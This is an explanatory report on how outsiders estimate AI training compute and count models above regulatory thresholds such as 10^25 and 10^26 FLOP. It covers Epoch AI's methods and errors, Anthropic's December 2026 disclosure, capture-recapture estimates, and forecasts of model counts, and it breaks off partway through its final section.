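For models with no usable details, Epoch AI has estimated training compute from scores on standard tests, since models trained with more compute tend to score better. It collected scores on exam-style tests such as MMLU and GPQA for models whose compute it knew. For each test, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, then used the curve to infer the compute of a model whose compute was unknown from its score. The final estimate is the median across the tests available for that model.

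To find out how well this works, the researchers withheld models with known compute and estimated them as if they were mysteries.

| Model withheld | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
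| Llama 3 8B (whole family withheld) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (whole family withheld) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B (whole family withheld) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. An error of that size matters most near a threshold. For example, the method put Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B above 10^25 FLOP, although both used less.

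Some of the error arises because scores flatten out near the top of a test, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. Suppose that on some test a model needs 1.6 times the compute to go from 50% to 60%. On a standard S-curve, going from 85% to 95% would then take about four times the compute. As models improve, more of them score near the top, where a point or two gained by luck can change the estimate a great deal.

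Progress in algorithms is a more serious problem because it biases the estimates upward. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute. If a new model is three times as efficient as the models used to fit the curve, the method will overestimate its compute threefold. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It still declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores because, it said, Google had released the model too late for a fair comparison.

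Epoch AI also declined to use the method on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, shows why. It compares models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text at the end of pre-training (lower is better). According to a Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137. Anyone inferring compute from these scores would rank o3 above GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 was stronger after pre-training.

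This makes the method least useful for the models outsiders most need to estimate, since the leading models of 2026 are reasoning models and their developers publish little about how they trained them. Estimators often rely instead on an informal argument that a better model from a richer company must have used more compute. Epoch AI placed GPT-4.1 above 10^25 FLOP partly because it outperformed GPT-4.5. It reasoned similarly about Inflection-2.5, a model from the American start-up Inflection. The company said the model had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 10^25 FLOP for the earlier, weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI raised its figure for Inflection-2.5 to 10^25. That adjustment moved the model up to the EU's threshold by assuming that a better model must have used at least as much compute, which can easily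 be wrong when training becomes more efficient.

### What counts towards the total

Even a developer with perfect logs has to decide which of its operations belong to the model. Reinforcement learning is the largest source of doubt. The model writes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the computer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, because there is no backward pass, and learning from it takes about six:

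C ≈ 2 × P × (tokens written) + 6 × P × (tokens learned from)

Pre-training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model then generates five trillion tokens during reinforcement learning and is trained on all of them, that adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.3 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. An outsider who knew only the pre-training figures would estimate that the model was below the threshold.

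The hardware count, by contrast, tends to overestimate compute, because chips usually run at much lower utilisation when a model is generating text than when it is being trained. If half of a developer's chip-hours went to training at 40% utilisation and half to generating text at 10%, the average was 25%, and an outsider who assumed 40% throughout would overestimate the total by 60%.

A rule that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler proposed, would avoid these problems, but it would depend on a boundary that developers can move. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that progress in algorithms can blur the line between training phases. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer facing a cap on pre-training could slip ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage.

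Synthetic data and distillation, which use a parent model's outputs to train a smaller one, raise the question of how much of the parent's compute to count toward the smaller model's total. Training a hypothetical parent with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while using it to generate a trillion tokens of training data for the smaller model would take only 10^24. Including the parent's training can therefore change the smaller model's total far more than any error in the estimate itself.

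Outsiders may not know whether a larger, unreleased model helped train a released one. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reports a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus, never released it, and used it to produce training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later denied that a larger or more expensive model played any part in training Sonnet, in a statement that Epoch AI quotes. Epoch AI's estimate of Sonnet's training compute, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from test scores, so it can't show whether a larger model was involved.

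Developers also build new models on old ones. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and 3 × 10^25 to train an improved version that starts from the same parameters, the improved version's cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^26. That is above the threshold in all three American states, although no single run was that large.

In the EU, the Commission's guidelines count the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train a parent model. When a developer keeps training its own model, the additional compute is added to the same total. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a company could normally use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for further training without becoming its provider.

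Developers may use either the operation count or the hardware count. The Commission allows an error of 30%, which is more than a company with its own logs should need. An outsider could also have stayed within 30% for Llama by using what Meta published. Estimates from test scores fall far outside that range. They are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an overestimate of that size is 120% too high.

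### Newer models that used less

A new flagship model does not always use more training compute than the last, though estimators often assume it does. In 2025 Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, even though GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch AI reasoned that OpenAI had built GPT-5 on a smaller base model and concentrated on reinforcement learning, which at the time yielded more improvement for the same compute.

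The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 fit this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the losses barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. This evidence is indirect, because loss reflects data and algorithm quality as well as compute, and it doesn't include reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted the comparison across generations.

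Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives GPT-4.5 a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The same list also describes GPT-4.5 as comparable in scale to xAI's Grok-3, which it puts at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about seven times as much. The ranking of the two models is probably more reliable than the total for either one.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less, and that people tended to overestimate the figure. He said that these models included some that had pushed the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan's article, published the same day, makes the same claim. The Chinese news site IT之家 covered McCandlish's post in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

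Few outsiders had estimated the compute behind those models. Epoch AI's list stops at models from 2025. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI scaled up from guesses about smaller Claude models to reach a "speculative" estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. McCandlish's statement doesn't contradict this estimate, because it concerns only models released in 2026. But anyone who assumed growth from 1.5 × 10^26 would have placed the large Claude models of 2026 well above 10^26.

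Nesov did publish a guess for later models in the Opus 4 series, and he revised it after the disclosure. He had worked out how large the model might be from what it would cost Anthropic to serve at its prices, and arrived at 650 billion active parameters. With 120 training tokens per parameter, the operation count gives

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

which matches the total he had given. After McCandlish's post he lowered the size to about 450 billion active parameters and the data to 60 tokens per parameter. Those inputs imply about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter of the original figure. The size counts twice here, once as P and again because Nesov ties the amount of data to it, so a 30% cut in parameters alone halves the total. If McCandlish's statement does cover these models, the earlier guess was at least three times too high.

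On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave a looser figure, associating leading frontier models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This is more than ten times what McCandlish reported for most of the year's Claude models, but it could be about right for the largest models, since Sacks was speaking of the industry in general.

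McCandlish gave no total for any model, and "less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25. "Most" also allows for exceptions. Anthropic sells its models in several sizes, and smaller ones such as Haiku and Sonnet help to make up the majority. Nesov thinks the biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, the company's strongest products could all be above the threshold in state law and the statement could still be true, provided that some of its other models set records when they were released.

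McCandlish also did not explain how Anthropic counts training compute, though according to backslashN, he clarified in a further post that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages. It is still unclear whether the totals include the generation of synthetic data, or the original run when one model builds on another. Nesov guesses, for example, that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training, and that one Opus model learned from Mythos. 机器之心 at one point says the claim is about a single training run, while IT之家 says it is about a model's training compute. Those numbers could be very different for a model built on an earlier one.

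Kaplan's explanation makes it more important how synthetic data is counted. He says better algorithms have driven most recent progress, and a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP. He also says compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. The estimates of Anthropic's chips are consistent with this. The 1.1 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents estimated for the end of 2025 could support about 120 to 140 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year at 35% utilisation, so a final run below that size would use less than 1% of the year's capacity. If Anthropic left large amounts of synthetic-data generation out of its totals, some of its models could be under 10^26 FLOP by its own count but over it by the Commission's.

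Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly verified the claim. The Commission is better placed than most to check it because it receives developers' compute figures for the largest models, but it doesn't publish those figures.

The timing also calls for some caution, because Anthropic was in the middle of a dispute over federal legislation. It had drafted its own bill, which Politico obtained in October, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), and since June it had wanted to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. Sacks made his remark about 10^27 while arguing against that lower threshold. Disclosing that capable models fall below 10^26 helped Anthropic's case. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and said that the lower threshold might affect it more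 than most of its rivals because it trains more efficiently. This makes the claim somewhat more credible, though a company also has commercial reasons to present itself as more efficient than its competitors.

The statement is probably true as worded. McCandlish is in a position to know, and Anthropic repeated the claim in an article under its chief science officer's name. It is much weaker evidence of how far off outside estimates have been, because nobody can match it to a particular model. It does suggest that those estimates were too high. Nesov's guess was too high if it concerned one of the models McCandlish meant, and the same assumption that better models are bigger would have misled people about GPT-5. A regulator who relied on such estimates would probably believe that the American thresholds covered more models than they do.

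The statement also leaves out every model that Anthropic has not released. Kaplan's article shows three of these, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a lower loss than any released Claude model and scores 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best released model. Kaplan gives no compute figure for any of the three.

If capable models take less compute to train, the training becomes easier to hide. BackslashN worries that this undermines proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that methods developed since then have cut the requirement to about a third. On those guesses, matching Fable 5 would still take 10^26 FLOP. About 26,000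 H100s could do that in 90 days at 50% utilisation, as could about 37,000 at 35%.

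## Lists of known models and what they miss

Counting the models above a compute threshold requires finding them and estimating the compute used to train each one. Epoch AI does this and publishes the results in a database, which by November 2026 held over 3,700 machine-learning models, the oldest from 1950. Most of them are far too small to concern a regulator. The relevant ones are the "large-scale" models, trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and a much shorter list of models above 10^25 FLOP. How complete these lists are depends on how Epoch AI looks for models.

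### How Epoch AI searches

Rahman and colleagues started their 2024 search with leaderboards, which rank models by test score, because models trained with the most compute tend to score best. On Papers With Code, a collection of machine-learning papers and test results, they examined the top model on every test with more than 100 submitted results, and every model with at least a billion parameters. On Hugging Face, a site for downloading models, they looked for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. They also checked two Stanford catalogues and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

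Because these sources may overlook developers outside the English-speaking world, the researchers repeated the search in 15 other languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Hebrew. They read the first 100 results for several AI terms in each language. Chinese was among the most productive, and Baidu searches for phrases such as "trillion parameter" turned up many large models the researchers had not known about. They then automated the foreign-language search, covering five languages a month, to try to find any model within three months of its release. By September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, an automated search for new models ran every week.

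The search for models above 10^25 FLOP was narrower. Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from companies with enough hardware for such a run, then checked leaderboards for any other model that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above the threshold. This filter is sensible, but it could miss a mediocre model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU would still presume that such a model poses systemic risk, though a regulator may not worry much about its abilities. Video models have no standard tests, so Epoch AI compared user preferences and developers' resources. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 are on the list because people preferred them to a Meta video model that had used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because both companies had plenty of chips.

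Many developers publish too little for anyone to estimate their training compute, and Epoch AI keeps a separate table for their models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3. To build the first version, Rahman and colleagues took models from 2022 onwards whose compute was unknown and dropped those with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion training data points. They also dropped fine-tuned versions of other models, and removed by hand any whose hardware or abilities suggested a smaller run. This table may be more useful to a regulator than the main one, because it shows which developers to ask for their compute figures.

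The search could not trace some products to a particular model. The security companies Darktrace and McAfee disclose little about the technology in their software. Salesforce's EinsteinGPT might have used an OpenAI model or one of Salesforce's own. The chat service YouChat had no model of its own and relied on OpenAI's. A count of AI products is therefore a poor measure of the number of training runs.

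### The counts so far

The table gives Epoch AI's main published counts. The October 2024 figures come from *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), and the May 2025 figures come from *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

| Date | Threshold | Models counted as above it | Uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10^23 FLOP | 81 | 86 |
| October 2024 | 10^23 FLOP | 127 | 94 |
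| May 2025 | 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 "likely" | Not given separately |
| June 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 22 |

The odds that an uncertain model exceeds the threshold differ by row. Epoch AI wrote that the 86 in the first row "may" be above 10^23 FLOP and that the 94 in the second "likely" were. It thinks the 22 in the last row are probably below 10^25 FLOP but can't rule out that they are above it. The May 2025 figure may combine confirmed and probable models, in which case the jump from 127 to 324 overstates how many new models appeared.

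In October 2024, Epoch AI knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold used by California, New York and Illinois. The first model above that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The only other model on the list of 33 models with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP is Claude Opus 4, and that estimate is speculative.

Much of that list is uncertain. Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 entries high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute estimate, only an argument that the model must be above the threshold. One high-precision entry, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch AI made the estimate. Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so lowering each estimate by a fifth would remove all six from the list.

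Errors of that size are well within what Epoch AI expects. In its main database, "confident" means accurate to within a factor of three in either direction, "likely" a factor of ten, and "speculative" a factor of thirty. Of the 25 models that have figures, 13 could fall below 10^25 if their figures were too high by a factor of three. Some of those figures are probably more accurate than that, since Inflection, for example, reported the figure for Inflection-2 itself. The 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out might also add to the total. The count of 33 is therefore a reasonable best guess, but corrections could change it by several models.

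The count is also out of date. In late November 2026, the page still listed 33 models, none newer than mid-2025. According to Epoch AI, developers announced an average of about two models above 10^25 FLOP per month during 2024. At that rate, they would have announced another 34 between June 2025 and November 2026, about doubling the list. The true number could be well above or below that, but 33 is probably far too low as a current figure. Epoch AI's main database grew from over 3,000 models to over 3,700 between September 2025 and November 2026, so it may contain large models that Epoch AI has not added to the published count.

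Even the counts for past years change. Rahman and colleagues count two models above 10^23 FLOP for 2020 in one passage and eleven in another. Two is probably the number released that year, since two older game-playing models had already passed the threshold in 2017. Eleven fits the total at the end of 2021, because adding the 21 models of 2022 gives 32, the total Epoch AI later reported for 2022. But Epoch AI's later page also gives a total of five for 2020, while the study's yearly figures imply four. The compilers may have found an older model or raised a compute estimate.

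Epoch AI's totals are also lower because it doesn't count each variant of a model as a separate training run. For example, it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This avoids counting dozens of minor variants, but a regulator whose rules apply to each released version would get a higher total from the same evidence.

### Notable models and the ones below them

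Epoch AI uses a smaller set of "notable" models for many of its trend estimates and for its forecasts of how many models will cross each threshold. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, attracting many citations, having over a million monthly users, costing a lot to train, or being historically important. Most of these criteria favour models that are among the largest of their time. OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the best-known models in the field, was trained with roughly 10^23 FLOP in 2020. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP in 2025 used about 1/4,600 of Grok-3's compute, so it needed some other distinction to qualify.

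The notable set therefore misses many smaller models. Of the 324 or more models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, Epoch AI classed 156 as notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. A count of notable models with estimates would have included about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI expects such a count to miss at least this large a share of models trained with a hundredth to a thousandth of the compute of the largest run.

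As the largest runs grow, the notable set misses more of the models above any fixed threshold, because more developers can afford a run at that threshold each year and fewer of the resulting models are remarkable enough to count as notable. The set is already a poor guide to how many models exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Most models above the 10^25 threshold are still notable because it is close to the largest known runs, but that will change if those runs keep growing.

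Tables of notable models by year also tend to show too few for recent years, though later editions will add some of the missing ones. The number of notable models with a known compute figure has fallen slightly since 2021, which readers might mistake for a slowdown in AI development. Epoch AI attributes the fall mostly to gaps in its data. A small model may need years to collect enough citations to count as notable, whereas a very expensive one qualifies as soon as it is released. Developers have also become more secretive, and Epoch AI could estimate compute for only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023.

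### Definitions that changed

Epoch AI has also changed what counts as notable. Its *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in early 2024, required more than 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion. By 2025, a training cost of over $1 million was enough to qualify. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which describes the database as of June 2026, requires more than 5,000 citations. It also sets the cost criterion at $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Staff may add other models that they judge equally notable, such as one that is unusually cheap for what it can do.

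The new cost threshold is 1% of the cost of the most expensive model, so it rises as that cost does. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million, which would set the threshold at $5 million. At $2 per hour of H100 time and 35% utilisation, $1 million pays for about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and $5 million for about 3 × 10^24. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore have counted as notable on cost alone under the old $1 million threshold, but not under the new one.

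In September 2025, Epoch AI defined a "frontier" model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. It still used the top ten in late July 2026, but had switched to the top five by 8 October. Going by the figures on the 10^25 list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was seventh when Anthropic released it in February 2025, so it would be a frontier model under the old definition but not the new one. That ranking is doubtful, because Epoch AI's range for its training compute means it could be anywhere from second place to well outside the top ten.

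It is hard to tell when some of these changes took effect. The May 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Changelog* has three entries since June 2024. In one, Epoch AI reports that it "clarified" the frontier criterion in May 2025, but none covers the higher citation requirement. In November 2026, the requirement on the database's public page was still 1,000 citations, although it had been 5,000 in the documentation since at least June. Researchers comparing counts from different years should keep copies of the data they used, because the current rules may not reproduce an old total.

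National totals seem to have shifted for similar reasons. Epoch AI counted six large-scale models from the United Kingdom in October 2024 and 41 in September 2025. Britain probably did not produce 35 such models in that time. The 2024 study classed models from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, as multinational if they came after DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in April 2023. Counting them as British would explain much of the increase. A British regulator relying on these figures could easily mistake a change in classification for rapid domestic growth.

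### Estimates that cross a threshold

A new estimate can also move a model across a threshold. Inflection-2.5 is on the 10^25 list only because Epoch AI raised its estimate. After Anthropic's disclosure, Vladimir Nesov revised his estimates for the later Opus 4 models from above the American states' threshold to below it. Nesov's figures were one commentator's guess, but Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 also fall on both sides of that threshold.

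The 10^25 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI said that it had better evidence for the size of the model's cluster and the length of the run than for the number of operations. It used a range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, the low values give

40,000 × (90 × 86,400) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

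and the high values give about 4.9 × 10^26. To bring the total down to 6.4 × 10^25, even the smaller cluster and shorter run would need a utilisation of only 21%. Epoch AI also expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million. That would buy far more than 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at ordinary rental prices.

GPT-4.5 was therefore probably above 10^26 FLOP, although the list puts it below. Correcting the entry would raise the number of listed models estimated above that threshold from two to three. It would also change how many models outsiders think the law covers and which developers they think a regulator should question. A developer's duties would stay the same, because under a fixed threshold they depend on the compute it actually used.

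### Estimating the models nobody listed

Epoch AI calls its coverage "most thorough" for language and vision models since 2018 and "quite sparse" for models from before 2010, but it doesn't estimate how many models are missing. Statisticians can estimate this kind of gap when they have two incomplete lists of the same population. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals, such as the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

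With lists of models, being on the first list takes the place of a mark. If the first list has A models, the second has B, and M models are on both, the estimated total is

T ≈ A × B ÷ M

Suppose one list of models above some threshold has 40 entries, another has 30, and 24 models are on both. The first list then contains 24 of the 30 models on the second, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all models above the threshold, there are 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 such models. The two lists together name 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different models, so about four are missing from both.

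This calculation needs only two lists, but it assumes that being on one list makes a model no more or less likely to be on the other. The assumption fails when compilers use the same sources or copy from each other. Suppose the compilers of the second list had found only 20 models themselves, 16 of which were also on the first. The estimate would be 40 × 20 ÷ 16 = 50. If they then copy ten more entries from the first list, their list grows to 30 and the overlap to 26, and the estimate falls to about 46. The two lists still contain 44 different models between them, but the estimated number missing drops from six to two.

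The Epoch AI guide credits Stanford's catalogue, AI Tracker, Alan Thompson's table of models and several other lists as sources of entries for Epoch AI's database. Comparing the database with any of these would therefore exaggerate its coverage.

The estimate is also too low when both lists favor famous models, even if neither list copies from the other. Imagine 100 models, half of them famous and half obscure. Each of two independent lists contains 90% of the famous models and 10% of the obscure ones, so each has 50 entries. About 41 models will be on both lists, and the formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 41 ≈ 61 models in total. The two lists together name about 59, so they seem to miss only about 2 models when they actually miss about 41.

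A search by Rahman and colleagues shows how this could happen in practice. They looked through academic papers and bibliographies for large models and found none that their other methods had missed. This is weak evidence that their list was complete, even though the formula would give an estimate of zero missing models for a complete overlap. Academic papers mostly cover models whose developers publish their work, and those models are also the easiest to find on leaderboards and download sites. The search had little chance of finding a model inside a security company's product.

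The method can also overestimate the number of models. If one list covers mainly American models and the other mainly Chinese ones, few models will be on both. With 40 and 30 entries and an overlap of six, the formula gives 200 models, even if the two lists together include nearly every model. Missed matches also raise the estimate. Developers release many versions of a model under similar names, and someone comparing the lists may not notice that two entries refer to the same one. In the example with 24 shared models, missing four of the matches would raise the estimate from 50 to 60.

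Adding a third list helps somewhat, because statisticians can then use the overlaps to estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other. A second list compiled in a completely different way would probably help more. For instance, the European Commission could compare the models that developers have reported to it with a public list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Copying would be much less of a problem, but the two lists would still not be fully independent, since well-known developers are more likely both to appear on public lists and to file reports.

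The overlap between two public lists cannot reveal models that had no chance of being on either. If developers had trained 20 more models above the threshold in the example and kept them all for internal use, the lists would still have 40 and 30 entries with 24 in common, and the estimate would still be 50. The estimate covers only models the compilers could have found, so it leaves out secret government models and most abandoned runs. It would also have left out the three unreleased models in Jared Kaplan's December 2026 article until Anthropic chose to mention them.

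## Statistical models that divide total compute among training runs

Researchers can also estimate the number of training runs by estimating the compute that goes into training each year, then applying a rule for how developers divide it among runs of different sizes. This doesn't require finding models one by one. Kumar and Manning (2025) used this approach in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* to forecast how many released models would exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028.

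### How a total becomes a number of runs

Suppose developers put 3 × 10^27 FLOP in one year into runs of between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Suppose also that they spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that runs of 1 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP get as much compute in total as runs of 2 to 4 × 10^26. The number of runs is then

N = C ÷ ln(b ÷ a) × (1/a − 1/b)

where C is the compute, a and b are the smallest and largest sizes, and ln is the natural logarithm. This gives 11.7, or about 12 runs. Twice the compute gives twice as many, 23 or 24. But if no run is larger than 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the original compute is enough for 18 runs, because none of it goes into bigger ones. The count therefore depends on the total, the size of the largest run, and the way developers spread compute below it. Kumar and Manning made an assumption about each.

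Kumar and Manning began with the growth of total AI compute. The training compute of Epoch AI's notable models grew by a factor of 6.3 a year from 2017 to 2023. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, gave a lower factor of 3.4. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, which produced a growth factor of 4.1 a year, and added random variation around it.

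They describe the factor of 3.4 as annual growth in all compute used for AI, but in Dean's forecast it applies only to the leading AI company. Dean forecasts that the world's stock of AI compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's share of it by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to about 3.4. Actual growth has been faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's computing power quadrupled. An annual growth factor of 4.1 is therefore too high for the world as a whole but reasonable for the companies that train the largest models.

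The next input is the share of compute used to train released models. Kumar and Manning set it at 40% for 2025 and 2026 and 30% for 2027 and 2028. These numbers also come from Dean, who estimated that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024 and labelled that part of the forecast a best guess. Epoch AI's GATE model puts training at 90% in 2024, possibly because it includes experiments.

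Kumar and Manning then limited the largest run to between 5 and 50% of the year's training compute, with a median of about 16%. In their data, GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the total in 2020, and Google's Minerva for 15% in 2022. They gave more weight to the low end of the range because they expected many developers to train models near the top, and a low share leaves room for that.

To divide the rest, they looked at how developers had spread compute from 2017 to 2023. If M is the largest run of the year, the fraction of training compute that went into models of size m or smaller was roughly

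(m ÷ M)^k

with k between 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, models in the next tenfold range down get 9%, and so on. Each range gets ten times as much compute as the one below, but its runs are also ten times as large, so every range contains about the same number of runs. A computer drew models at random from each range until it had used up that range's compute. It repeated the whole forecast 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

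### The forecasts

Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90% intervals). The table shows their medians for each year, with the intervals in brackets, beside the median of a forecast that Epoch AI published a month later. Epoch AI gives its totals for the start of each year, so the table lists them under the end of the previous year.

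| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | Over 200 |

Kumar and Manning treat their medians as a lower bound because they fitted the pattern only to notable models, a set that omits more of the models above a fixed threshold as the largest runs grow. Their median assumptions imply a largest run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, roughly 2,000 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then be as unremarkable as one trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP was when Grok-3 came out.

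One possible correction gives smaller models a larger share of compute, with k between 0.5 and 0.7. This raises the 2028 median for 10^25 from 165 to 359, but the median for 10^26 only from 81 to 113. The intervals in the table reflect uncertainty about the inputs but don't account for models missing from the data, so the true number above 10^25 could exceed 306 even if every input were right.

The medians are lower bounds only with respect to this gap in coverage. They could still be too high if compute grows more slowly than assumed or developers choose smaller runs. The medians also differ from the number of models subject to legal duties. For instance, some developers will never offer their models in the EU, and some of the models may not count as general-purpose AI.

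Epoch AI instead projected the largest run first and then derived total compute. It estimated the largest run from the cost of the computing cluster, the computing speed that a dollar buys, and the length of the run, and projected that it would grow 4.6-fold each year. It also assumed that the number of notable models released each year would grow by 18%, reaching 162 in 2030. It sized those models according to the distribution since 2010, which put 11 of the 2030 models within a factor of ten of the largest. The resulting total was about five times the largest run, so the largest run takes about 20% of total compute, close to Kumar and Manning's 16%.

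Epoch AI also ran a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up, and an aggressive one, in which a single cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030. The conservative scenario gives about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. The aggressive one gives about 80 by the start of 2027 and 528 by 2030. An early version of the median scenario implied more electricity use in 2030 than seemed plausible, so the researchers cut the assumed cost of its largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

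The two medians for the end of 2026, 24 and 30, are close, but this is weak support for either because both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's notable models. When tested on past years, Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the model to those same years, and some intervals were very wide, such as 36 to 128 for models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2023. Epoch AI ran a harder test, fitting the trend to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. The average error was five models across four thresholds, and 8.5 with data only up to 2019.

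### The largest run matters more than the total

A simplified version of Kumar and Manning's model shows why the count is so uncertain. With k equal to 1, the number of new runs above a threshold L in a year is about

N = (1 ÷ s) × ln(s × T ÷ L)

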